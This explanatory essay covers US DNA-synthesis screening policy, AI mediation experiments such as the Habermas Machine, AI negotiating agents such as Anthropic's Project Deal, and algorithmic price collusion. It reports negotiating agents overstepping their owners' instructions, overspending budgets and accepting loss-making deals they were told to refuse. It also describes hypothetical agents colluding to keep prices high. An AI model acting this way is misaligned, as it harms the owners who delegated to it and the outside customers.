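On 5 November 2026 the White House published a replacement policy. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, certified suppliers must screen orders with NIST-verified software, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be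 barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole university. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

Verification is the biggest improvement. Under the 2024 rules, the government largely took suppliers' word that they were screening. NIST will now test screening software, and the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers, as CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains. The list will help honest laboratories, but it may also help attackers work out which suppliers don't screen.

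The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA instead of ordering it. New machines will have to refuse any job that verified screening software hasn't authorised. But Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, points out that many older machines are already in use. The government encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to buy them back or offer trade-ins, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*.

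The largest gap is that privately funded laboratories and individuals can still buy from anyone. A supplier with both federally funded and private customers may find it simpler to screen everybody. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to screen, and an attacker might look for one. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could close this gap, but neither has become law. NIST may also lack the money to do its part, because its new duties depend on available funding.

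Britain published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers in October 2024. The European Commission has included screening in a biotechnology bill, according to ARI (2026), an American advocacy group. A common rule is especially useful in the EU because goods move freely between member states, so a supplier in the least strict country could serve customers in all the others.

Countries may be able to get foreign suppliers to screen orders without a treaty. Hopkins argues that if American rules determine who can sell to American customers, suppliers elsewhere may start screening to keep their access to that market. This is more likely to influence a large exporter than a small company that sells only in its own country.

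Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects the American policy to make misuse harder. He hopes it will lead suppliers to screen all their customers, which would make it more difficult for a skilled person working alone to get dangerous DNA. Gronvall warns that screening does nothing about the many ways to modify a pathogen without making its DNA from scratch. She would also spend more on vaccines and on preparing hospitals, which would save lives in a natural pandemic as well as a deliberate one.

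## AI as a neutral mediator between people

DNA suppliers already know which agreement would help them, and mainly need someone to enforce it. In many other disputes, nobody has yet found an agreement that would help both sides. For example, a hospital might want its scanner's manufacturer to approve security fixes within a week, while the manufacturer refuses for fear of blame if a fix goes wrong. Both might prefer a deal in which the hospital tries each fix on one machine overnight and accepts the risk, but neither suggests it. A good mediator might propose it, and AI could make mediation cheap enough for disputes that don't justify hiring a person.

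### Why people miss good deals

Negotiators miss better deals partly because they keep secrets. Suppose a shop owner wants to buy a web address for a product that launches in ten days. If she mentions the launch, the seller might offer a quick transfer, which costs him nothing, but he might also ask for another $1,000. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) points out that both sides share the gains from such a disclosure, but only the person who makes it takes the risk. So she doesn't mention the launch, and the deal leaves out the quick transfer.

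Even people with nothing to hide miss good deals, because there are so many to consider. A contract with ten terms and three options for each has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible versions. Negotiators also tend to assume that whatever one side gains, the other loses. Yang and Nyarko cite Thompson and Hrebec's review of 32 studies, which found that in about one in five agreements, the two sides wanted the same outcome on an issue but failed to get it.

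AI should be able to help with the search, since a model can quickly compare thousands of versions of a contract. Secrecy is a harder problem, and part of it has no solution.

### A limit on every mediator

*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) studies a simple negotiation between a seller with one object and a potential buyer. Each knows what the object is worth to them but has only a rough idea of what it is worth to the other. A mediator privately asks each what the object is worth to them, then decides whether they trade and at what price.

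An ideal mediator would arrange a trade whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does. Each side would do best by honestly reporting how much it values the object if the other did the same, neither would expect to lose by taking part, and nobody else would have to put in money. By the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, no scheme can meet all these conditions if the buyer's and seller's ranges of possible values overlap and any value within each range could occur.

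The theorem covers ordinary haggling too. For any way of bargaining, one can imagine a mediator who asks both sides for their true values, works out how each would have haggled, and imposes the result. If one side could gain by lying to this mediator, it could have gained by haggling differently. So while the theorem's assumptions hold, neither better bargaining rules nor a more intelligent mediator can get around it.

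In the standard example, each side's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The buyer's value is higher half the time, and when it is, the gap averages 1/3, so an ideal scheme would produce an average gain of 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6.

Suppose that each side secretly names a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. If sellers were honest, a buyer who values the object at 0.6 would do better by naming 0.5. He would pay less in each trade and lose only trades that gained him little. Sellers have the same reason to name a price that is too high. The economists Chatterjee and Samuelson found a pair of strategies that neither side gains by changing alone. The seller asks for two-thirds of her value plus 1/4, and the buyer offers two-thirds of his plus 1/12.

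A seller with a value of 0.4 then asks for about 0.52, and a buyer with a value of 0.6 offers about 0.48. They don't trade, although any price between 0.4 and 0.6 would benefit both. If the buyer's value is 0.8, he offers about 0.62 and they trade at 0.57.

Under these strategies, the buyer and seller trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4, which happens 9/32 of the time. The gap in those cases averages 1/2, so the average gain is 9/32 × 1/2 = 9/64. This is about 84% of the ideal 1/6, and Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no feasible scheme does better. The scheme loses 44% of the worthwhile trades but only 16% of the gains, because the lost trades are the least valuable ones.

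Fixing the price in advance is much simpler and does nearly as well. Kang and Vondrák (2019), in *Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade*, calculate that with a price of 1/2, which each side can only accept or refuse, the average gain is 1/8, or 75% of the ideal. Neither side has a reason to lie, because nothing they say can change the price. A subsidy could make the missed trades happen, but it would have to average at least 1/6, which equals the entire ideal gain.

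The 84% applies only to this example. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the two values are independent, the best feasible scheme always captures at least half of the possible gains, and that no higher guarantee is possible.

An AI mediator that relies on what people tell it can't recover the last 16% in the example. But real negotiators often do worse than the best feasible scheme, and a mediator could recover some of that difference.

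Real negotiations also break some of the theorem's assumptions. Most involve more than one object and one price, which sometimes helps. Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading*, finds that getting both sides to take part can cost less when they trade several different assets that partly substitute for each other. Segal-Halevi and Hassidim (2017), in *Truthful Bilateral Trade is Impossible even with Fixed Prices*, show that a price fixed from outside removes the problem for a single object, provided the scheme only has to arrange trades both sides would accept at that price. But the problem returns with several units or several kinds of goods. Adding terms gives a mediator more options but doesn't reliably remove the incentive to lie.

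People may also be bad at lying to their own advantage. *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (Crawford, 2015) analyses traders who think only one or two steps ahead. In the midpoint game, those who think one step ahead tend to bargain too aggressively and lose more good trades than the standard theory predicts, while those who think two steps ahead tend to be too timid and lose fewer. A mediator could therefore exceed the theorem's limit with some real people, though this may not last if they start asking AI assistants how much to exaggerate.

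### Improving a deal after the handshake

In 1985 Howard Raiffa, who studied negotiation, suggested bringing in a mediator after the two sides have reached a deal by themselves. The mediator talks to each side in private and proposes a better deal, which replaces the first only if both accept. Raiffa called this a post-settlement settlement.

Yang and Nyarko of Stanford University tested the idea in January 2026 with AI as the mediator. They recruited 344 American adults online and put them in pairs to negotiate a fictional sale by text chat. In the scenario, a geography teacher had bought a web domain by mistake, and a small business owner wanted it. Each participant received $3 plus a bonus of up to $3, depending on how good the final deal was for them. Both members of a pair could earn the full bonus.

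The first deal was final for some randomly chosen pairs. In the other pairs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 interviewed each person privately for three minutes. It had access to the first deal and the chat, but not to the confidential instructions about each person's situation, so its information was limited to what people chose to reveal. It then used both interviews to draft a revised deal.

Both people accepted the revision in 65 of 75 pairs, or 87%. In nine pairs only one person accepted, and in one pair neither did. On a seven-point scale, people with the mediator rated their satisfaction with the final deal at 5.64 on average, compared with 4.90 for people without it. The difference is 0.74 points (margin of error 0.38 to 1.11). They also rated the deal 0.71 points fairer, but no clearer or easier to carry out.

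The mediator kept the price the same in 73 of the 75 revisions and lowered it in the other two. It mainly added other terms, which only 12 of the 75 first deals had included but every revision did. Seventy revisions covered the date of the sale or how the buyer would pay, and 65 covered the work and fees involved in transferring the domain. The study doesn't show that the model found ingenious deals, because a lawyer would probably have suggested most of these terms, though people selling a web domain for $2,500 don't usually hire one.

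The timing makes it safer for people to be open. Before they agree on a price, the seller can use the shop owner's launch date to demand more money. Once they have agreed on $2,500, he can't use it to undo that deal, because the deal stands unless she accepts a new one. Mentioning the launch therefore leaves her no worse off, and the seller may admit that he wants to finish quickly too.

An auction experiment supports this explanation. As Yang and Nyarko describe it, Onderstal and Yang had suppliers compete for a project and told them which location the buyer would value most. That location was also the cheapest for the suppliers, so revealing it early could lead them to underbid each other. Only 42% of suppliers recommended it before the auction, but 94% of winners did afterwards, when they could keep the savings.

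Waiting doesn't remove all the risk. Suppose a quick transfer is worth $800 to the shop owner. A revised deal could include it and raise the price by $700, and she would accept because she still comes out $100 ahead. Because she was open about what she wanted, the seller gets most of the extra gain, though she keeps all of her gain from the first deal. A seller who expects a second round might leave the quick transfer out of the first deal to charge for it later. The people in the experiment knew about the second round from the start, but no revision raised the price.

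Earlier computer systems did much worse at improving finished deals. Yang and Nyarko report that Gettinger and colleagues studied 163 pairs whose first deals could have been better for both sides. Only 52 pairs entered the second round, and 21 improved their deal, about one in eight of the original 163. Such systems calculated improvements from preferences that people had entered as numbers before negotiating, and people had to reopen talks with each other to adopt one. This process is much harder for people than giving an interview and making a yes-or-no decision.

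The study's main weakness is how it measured success. Nobody really bought or sold a domain, and the researchers asked people how satisfied they were instead of calculating what each had gained. With at most $6 at stake, people may accept extra terms because they sound sensible and promising them has no consequences. The instructions also said that the AI would look for "win-win improvements", and the other pairs had no interview. Some of the 0.74 points may therefore come from the attention people received in the interview, or from being offered something described as an improvement. Yang and Nyarko acknowledge these limits and suggest repeating the test with gains that researchers can score.

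### The Habermas Machine

Political disagreements usually involve more than two people and have no price to settle. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind built an AI mediator for such disagreements, which they describe in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They called it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, a theorist who proposed that rational people will reach agreement if they deliberate under ideal conditions.

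A group of about five people gets a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and each person privately writes a short opinion. One language model then drafts many possible group statements. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), the team's later account, gives 32 as an example. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how they would rank the drafts, and the program uses the predicted rankings to hold a simulated election. The group members then rank the leading drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The models use the criticisms to draft revised statements, which the group ranks. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

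The election tends to favour compromises. Suppose two people want the voting age lowered, two want to keep it at 18, and one wants to try 16 in local elections first. The first four all rank the local trial second. A voting rule that compares drafts in pairs therefore chooses the trial, because it beats each of the other drafts by three votes to two, although only one person likes it best.

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators by forming 75 groups of six and randomly choosing one member of each to mediate. These mediators received training and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time.

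That is a narrow win over amateurs, who had no round of criticism to learn from. The machine's statements were longer (126 words compared with 105), but people still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside judges found them clearer and better at capturing the majority's view. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, however, the judges found no significant difference in how well they included the minority. The machine's clearest advantage is speed, since it wrote a statement in seconds while people needed several minutes.

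The machine also brought people's views closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the two sides, so a group that splits 80% to 20% scores 60. The score rose by about eight points on average, and in one set of groups the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%. The score didn't change among people who only read and rated each other's opinions. But views converged in a similar way when the human mediator's statement beat the machine's, so private mediation may matter more than whether a person or a machine does it.

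Minority opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements, equal to the minority's average share of a group. The weight rose to 36% after the round of criticism. Even so, people's own views moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

The team repeated the experiment with 200 people who matched the British population in age, ethnicity and other respects. They found some evidence that separate groups shifted in the same direction on five of nine questions. Support for having fewer people in prison, for example, rose from 60% to 75%. Views on Brexit, which people had argued about for years, didn't change.

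Unlike members of a real citizens' assembly, these participants heard no expert witnesses, and the machine doesn't check facts. If everyone in a group believes something false, the machine can produce a well-written statement that repeats it.

AI can also improve a political conversation without bringing people's views closer. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in an online chat about a divisive policy an AI assistant that suggested different wording. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views, though neither changed their position on the policy.

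Since 2024, critics have mostly objected to what the machine is designed to do. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises several objections. Volpe argued in 2025 that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason for themselves, and that Habermas never said deliberation should be steered towards consensus. Palomo Hernández argued that the choice of what to optimise, the training data and the voting method all build in a particular idea of what deliberation is for. Oleart and Palomo Hernández added that treating political conflict as a technical problem depoliticises it.

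Tessler and colleagues partly anticipated this criticism. They wrote that a statement can record several views, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of where they still disagree. They also conceded that private mediation gives people no chance to build relationships. *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, raises a similar concern and argues that AI should strengthen the human side of deliberation.

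AI mediation is limited in practice because people still have to read, write and come back for the next round, however fast the mediator is. *Habermolt* (2026) makes this point and proposes that AI agents deliberate on people's behalf.

A larger limit for reducing risk is that a group statement doesn't commit anyone to anything. Five people can endorse a statement about climate change without changing how they live, whereas the sale of a web domain ends in a contract.

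### When the parties are hostile

Both experiments brought together strangers who had little to lose and no reason to harm each other. Hostile parties have more to gain by misleading the mediator. Suppose the mediator chooses between drafts X and Y by adding up scores out of ten. Two people score X at 6 and Y at 4, and a third scores X at 4 and Y at 6, so X wins by 16 to 14. If the third person exaggerates and scores X at 0 and Y at 10, Y wins by 18 to 12.

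The Habermas Machine counts rankings instead of scores, which stops this kind of exaggeration. Tessler and colleagues give that as a reason for the design. But the machine predicts the rankings from what people write, so someone might still gain by writing a more extreme opinion than they hold.

Waiting until after a first deal to reveal a secret protects it only if the other side has no further use for it. The shop owner's launch date is useless to the seller after the sale. But two countries that have just signed a ceasefire will negotiate again and may fight again. A general who tells the mediator that his troops are short of fuel takes a serious risk, because the enemy could still use that information if it leaked.

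A rival may also refuse a deal because it helps the other side. Suppose a revised agreement between two AI companies would earn A $2 million and B $5 million. A would accept if it cared only about its own profits, but it would refuse if it cared mainly about keeping up with B, because B would gain $3 million more. Yang and Nyarko reduced this motive by telling people that they weren't competing for the bonus.

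In the race between two AI companies, both already know which agreement would be better, but they lack a way to enforce it, such as confidential inspection. A mediator could do more if the only obstacle were each company's doubt about the other, but it would need a way to tell a company that really prefers caution from one that is pretending to.

The hospital and the scanner manufacturer are much better placed to use an AI mediator. Neither wants to harm the other, a court can enforce their contract, and they have many terms to trade.

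### One model in every dispute

A bias in a human mediator affects only the disputes that person handles, and across many mediators these biases would partly cancel out. If thousands of mediators run on the same model, they may all have the same bias. Suppose the model slightly favours whoever writes more fluently, and gives that side $52 of every $100 gained from a deal instead of $50. Nobody would notice this in a single dispute, but over 100,000 disputes with $5,000 to gain in each, it would shift $10 million from less fluent people to more fluent ones.

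Tessler and colleagues checked whether bias in the Habermas Machine explained why separate groups had shifted in the same direction. Groups whose statements leaned further towards a position were slightly more likely to move towards it, but the link was weak enough to be due to chance. The result is evidence against large biases but doesn't rule out small ones, and it covers only one model on nine British political questions.

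Using mediators from different developers would reduce the danger. For example, two models could each draft a revised deal, and the parties could pick the one they prefer. As with Drexler's AI critics, this helps only if the models have different blind spots.

### Who controls the mediator

Myerson and Satterthwaite also worked out what happens if the buyer and the seller can trade only through a broker who wants to maximise profit. In the example with values from 0 to 1, the broker arranges a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/2, twice the gap that the best scheme requires. They trade one time in eight, and the average gain falls to 1/12. The broker keeps half of that, and the buyer and the seller share the remaining 1/24, a quarter of what was possible.

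*Gains-from-Trade in Bilateral Trade with a Broker* (2024) shows that the outcome can be worse in other settings, where trade through such a broker may achieve only an arbitrarily small share of the possible gains. The broker's power depends on the parties having no alternative, so competition between AI mediators would limit it. A company whose model handled most of the disputes in an industry would have more freedom to exploit its position.

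Who controls a mediator matters even if the operator doesn't want money. Suppose four people rate draft A at 7 and a fifth rates it at 1, while all five rate draft B at 5. Draft A wins by 29 to 25 if the scores are added up, but draft B wins if only the least satisfied person's score counts. Tessler and colleagues note that an operator can adjust the voting rule to give minorities more influence. That could make a mediator fairer, but an operator who can change the rule secretly can also pick one that produces the result they want.

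One proposed safeguard is to give the mediator's operator a legal duty of loyalty to both sides. As Yang and Nyarko recount, Khan and Pozen object that a company can't be loyal to its users when it also owes loyalty to its shareholders. Tuch replies that the law already deals with people who owe duties to several parties. Yang and Nyarko think the objection is weaker for a mediator that serves two people in one transaction and makes no money from their information. The mediator in their experiment fit that description, but a company with investors might be tempted to sell what its mediator learns.

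The right to refuse also gives some protection, because a biased mediator can't force either side to accept something worse than the first deal. But it can still propose a revision that gives one side 90% of the extra gain, and both sides may sign. People outside the deal can't refuse it, even if it harms them.

Governments would probably want stronger guarantees than a duty of loyalty. A Chinese negotiator has little reason to confide in a model on an American company's servers, and vice versa. The two governments could make leaks less likely by running a freely downloadable model on a computer that both sides guard. But neither could easily be sure that the model had no hidden bias toward the country that built it.

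## AI agents that bargain for their owners

Someone who distrusts a shared mediator can send their own AI agent instead. The agent owes nothing to the other side, and it can haggle over purchases too small to be worth an hour of a person's time, such as a $12 lamp. Large companies have started to do this. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports that Walmart uses AI agents to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. But private information can still block good deals, because each agent has a reason to hide what its owner would accept.

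### A market run by agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which AI agents did all the buying and selling for 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. Anthropic turned each person's answers into instructions for their agent and gave each agent $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings and haggled in ordinary language on Slack, the company's chat system. They had to do this without consulting their owners, who couldn't step in.

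Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, with the same people and goods. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of running on Opus or on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one of the four markets, an all-Opus one, was real, and participants didn't learn which until they had answered a survey about all four. Agents in the real market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and their owners then met to hand over the goods.

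In the two mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as the seller and paid $2.45 less as the buyer. Each difference is about a fifth of the median price of $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

The price differences only moved money from one colleague to another. Similarly, the extra deals made for people with Opus agents may mostly have been deals that other people would otherwise have made. The real market had 186 deals, while the other three, two of which included Haiku agents, averaged about 199, so the weaker Haiku agents don't seem to have reduced the total much.

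People with the weaker model apparently didn't notice their disadvantage. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated deals made by Opus at 4.05 and deals made by Haiku at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. This sample is too small to rule out that people noticed a difference, because chance would be an unlikely explanation only if at least 20 of the 28 had preferred the same model. These people could see all four sets of results, but in an ordinary market, someone who gets $38 for a bike has no way to learn that a better agent would have got $65.

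Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had given in their interviews. Skilled instructions may matter more. MIT Sloan describes a contest in which people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents, which then held over 180,000 negotiations. Liang and Xu report that the contest's organisers found that the strategy in the instructions was a central influence on the results.

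Project Deal was a friendly market in which volunteers from Anthropic, the company that made the agents, traded with colleagues. No shop wrote listings to exploit weaknesses in the agents, and nobody tried to trick them into revealing an owner's limit. Anthropic warns that both could happen in real commerce.

The number of deals is also a poor measure of what people gained. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had, which counts as a successful deal. In a follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices had agents trade books for them after a five-minute chat about their taste. Agents' and owners' rankings of ten books agreed on 61% of the possible pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The agents traded well, but the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about their owners.

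Agents may also fail at simpler purchases. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) reports that shopping agents failed nearly half the time in a test by Visa.

### What a weaker agent costs

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over real products, including phones, cars and houses, in a controlled setting. The seller's agent knew an estimate of the wholesale price, and the buyer's agent had a budget. Stronger models generally got better deals in both roles. According to Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more than if both agents had been equally capable, or about $600 on a $30,000 car.

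The seller's choice of model affected the discount more than the buyer's. Against the weakest seller model, the best and worst buyer models got discounts only 2.6 percentage points apart, whereas against the weakest buyer model, the discount varied by 14.9 points depending on the seller's model. Shoppers might therefore gain little by paying for a better agent, while shops might gain a lot. Project Deal found no such imbalance, so it may depend on the goods or the models.

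Some agents also broke their instructions. One buyer's agent with a $500 budget bought an iPhone for $900. Other agents sold goods below cost. Buyers' agents with generous budgets settled too early, although Zhu and colleagues had told them to get the lowest possible price. An owner who honestly tells such an agent that she could afford more may therefore pay more.

### Why nearly every negotiation can succeed and still lose money

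Liang and Xu tested newer models on a harder problem. A manufacturer makes a product for $30 a unit, and a shop resells it for $60. The shop knows whether demand will be high, at about 80 units, or low, at about 40. The manufacturer thinks the two are equally likely. The agents take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, for up to ten rounds, and get nothing if they fail to agree. A shop that expects high demand has a reason to pretend it will be low, because looking less profitable helps it argue for paying less.

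The agents agreed in 98.9% of negotiations, but that figure doesn't reflect how long they took. Suppose a contract is worth $1,000 if both sides accept it in the first round, and loses 10% of its value with each further round. If they agree in round three, it is worth 0.9² × $1,000, or $810. If it loses 30% a round, it is worth only $490, but both deals count towards the agreement rate just as a first-round deal would.

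Agents that followed the theory perfectly would need 1.25 rounds on average, but the models took 2.98. One reason is that manufacturers usually opened by proposing about 60 units, halfway between the two levels of demand, which suited neither kind of shop. In theory, the manufacturer should open with a contract that only a shop with high demand would accept, so that it can tell from the shop's answer whether demand is high or low.

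The table compares Liang and Xu's three groups of models against perfect play. The middle columns give the share of the possible gains that the two sides captured together.

| Agents | Average rounds | Gains if waiting is free | Gains if waiting is costly | Deals in which one side loses money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best models | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| Middle models | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
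| Weakest models | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |
| Perfect play | 1.25 | 100% | 96.4% | none |

The best models wrote the best contracts but took the longest, so they had no advantage once delay reduced the value of a deal. Across all the models, delay eliminated 21% to 34% of the possible gains, depending on how impatient Liang and Xu had made the two sides.

A real company might lose much less from delay, because a round between two agents takes seconds. Liang and Xu treat the cost of waiting as a stress test and don't claim to have measured what delay costs companies. The loss would be real if a manager took a day to approve each offer, or if the goods were about to lose value, like Christmas decorations in December.

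The last column of the table shows a more immediate risk. Liang and Xu told every agent to refuse contracts that would lose money, but the weakest models still made such deals in almost a fifth of negotiations. Most of these deals came from two older models that don't reason step by step before answering. A simple program could block them by calculating each side's expected profit before anyone signs.

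### How the gains are divided

The stronger model also took a larger share when Liang and Xu paired two of OpenAI's models. A shop using the smaller GPT-5-mini got 35% of the gains when it bargained with a manufacturer using GPT-5.2. When the models swapped roles, the shop got 52%. But general ability predicted the split poorly when the models came from different companies. Alibaba's best model, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to the best models from Google and OpenAI.

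Patience had an even larger effect. Liang and Xu told both agents how much each side would lose by waiting, and the more patient side usually got more. In the negotiations between OpenAI's two models, the shop's share ranged from about 26% when it was the less patient side to about 67% when it was the more patient. A person who needs parts by Friday can't easily bargain as if she could wait another month, but she can instruct an agent to bargain that way.

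This creates another coordination problem. Each company might get a larger share by making its agent more patient, but if both do it, neither gains an advantage and the talks take longer. Negotiations between two patient agents took 3.39 rounds, compared with 2.63 to 3.09 under the other settings. In practice, though, the other side might not believe that an agent is as patient as it seems.

Agents are surprisingly bad at exploiting what they know about each other. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had agents negotiate ten terms of a car sale, such as price, delivery date and warranty. Each agent had its own priorities, and scored 0 for a deal no better than walking away and 1 for its ideal deal. When the researchers gave the seller a ranked list of what the buyer wanted, the buyer's average score rose from 0.65 to 0.72, while the seller's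 fell from 0.45 to 0.40.

The seller's drop is small enough to be chance, but the list plainly didn't help the seller. The agents' written reasoning shows that they understood the other side's priorities, but the sellers tended to give buyers what they wanted without asking for enough in return. When both sides had a list, their combined score rose by about 5%, so the information improved the deals somewhat. Requiring agents to state before each offer what they would give and what they wanted back didn't make the deals more efficient.

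The final price depended much more on the first price anyone mentioned than on how much either side cared about price. *The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in other models. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the correlation between opening and final prices was 0.91, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Some correlation is expected, since a seller with higher costs has good reason to open and settle higher. But a seller who knows that the buyer's agent is easily swayed could profit by opening with an absurdly high price.

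Revealing a secret to such agents is therefore less dangerous than revealing it to a skilled human negotiator, who would charge the shop owner in the mediation experiment extra for a quick transfer. Cosentino and colleagues tested two models released in 2025, and later models may exploit secrets more skilfully.

### What delegation adds

AI agents probably increase total gains mainly by making deals that people wouldn't have bothered to make. Most of the goods in Project Deal were too cheap to be worth an afternoon of haggling, and 46% of the people Anthropic asked said they would pay for a service like this.

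There is less evidence that agents improve deals people would have negotiated anyway. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), groups of three traded coloured chips that each player valued differently. In one version of the game, groups of people achieved 59% of the possible gains and groups of language models up to 62%. A program written specially for the game reached up to 80%, which fits LeCun's point that specialised systems do best when the rules are fixed. The language models were from 2024, and *PieArena* (2026) rates newer ones as equal to business-school students at negotiating.

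Delegation more clearly affects how the gains are divided, because the owner of the better agent tends to get more. This could widen existing inequality. Suppose a better agent costs $240 a year and saves its owner 2% on everything it buys, compared with a free agent. A household that spends $20,000 a year through the agent saves $400, which more than covers the price. A household that spends $5,000 saves only $100, so it does better with the free agent. The richer household then has an advantage in every deal between them.

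The poorer household could still be better off than it is today. Someone who hates haggling and always pays the asking price might save money even with a weak agent. The danger is greatest when that person sells to a company with the best model, since they couldn't tell from the price or the conversation how much better they could have done.

People may also keep more control than is good for them financially. Yang and Nyarko cite a 2026 experiment by Zhu and colleagues in which more than 200 people preferred an AI adviser that left decisions to them, although they got better results when the AI negotiated for them.

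### People outside the deal

A deal that suits both owners can still harm someone who has no agent in the negotiation. Suppose a warehouse and a delivery company agree on night deliveries, which earn them $10,000 a year between them. The lorries wake 1,000 neighbours, each of whom would pay $30 a year to sleep undisturbed, so the neighbours' total loss is $30,000 a year. If the deal used to be too much trouble to negotiate, and AI agents made it easier to negotiate, they have left the companies and neighbours together $20,000 a year worse off.

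In principle, cheap bargaining could also solve this problem. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining cost nothing, the people a deal harms could pay the others to change it. A thousand people could never meet to negotiate with the companies over a warehouse's night deliveries, but their AI agents could. If each person offered $11, the companies would earn $11,000 by stopping the deliveries, $1,000 more than they earn by making them.

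But each neighbour does best if the other 999 pay, so even with better agents, each has a reason to tell their agent to offer nothing. The neighbours also have to know about the deal before the lorries arrive, and anyone who can't spare $11 has no say. Whether the neighbours should have to pay at all depends on whether the law gives the warehouse a right to make noise or gives them a right to quiet, and bargaining can't settle that.

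People without agents could also lose when sellers adjust to customers who have them. Suppose a car-hire company needs $80 per rental to break even. It advertises $70 and makes the other $10 from an optional extra that is ticked by default. If half the customers have agents that untick it, the company collects an average of only $5 per customer from the extra and must advertise $75. Customers with agents then pay $75, and everyone else pays $85, up from $80.

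Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, looked for this effect in simulated car-hire markets. Renters with assistants would have saved $13.70 a day if sellers hadn't reacted, and they still saved $8.70 after sellers raised their advertised prices. Of that $8.70, $3.70 came from the assistants making sure that people got a car at all. Sellers also cut their hidden fees for everybody, so renters without assistants paid only about $0.40 more, a difference small enough to be chance. In other versions of the market, with different seller models or rules for setting fees, renters without assistants paid more in some cases and less in others.

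The simulation is weak evidence about real customers, because language models played every renter. These simulated renters read the small print on 82.5% of days, while studies that track real shoppers find that at most 1% open such terms. Companies with less attentive customers may have less reason to drop their fees. *When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026) warns more generally that simulated markets can produce precise-looking figures even when the simulated sellers don't respond sensibly to profit.

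*Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Anthropic has been asking law firms how they defend a client without crushing the other side. An agent that learned this would treat the other side more fairly, but that wouldn't help people outside the negotiation, such as a warehouse's neighbours. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) asks whether people harmed by dealings among many agents can reach anyone with the authority to remedy the harm. Baronchelli expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms.

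Harming outsiders can even be the purpose of a deal. If the agents of two rival shops agreed to keep prices high, both owners would benefit and their customers would pay more.

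## Pricing algorithms that keep prices high

Two rival shops can keep prices high without making a deal if each expects the other to respond to a price cut by cutting its own price. Economists call this tacit collusion, and pricing software can learn it by trial and error.

### Why a seller might not undercut

Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road and each earns 5 per period at a high price. If one undercuts the other slightly, it takes all the customers and earns about 10 for one period. The other then cuts its price to cost, and neither earns anything from then on.

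Whether undercutting pays depends on how much a station values later profits. If one unit of profit in the next period is worth δ today, keeping the price high is worth 5 + 5δ + 5δ² + …, or 5/(1 − δ). Undercutting brings in 10, so keeping the price high pays when δ is at least 1/2. It is worth 50 if δ is 0.9, but only about 7 if δ is 0.3.

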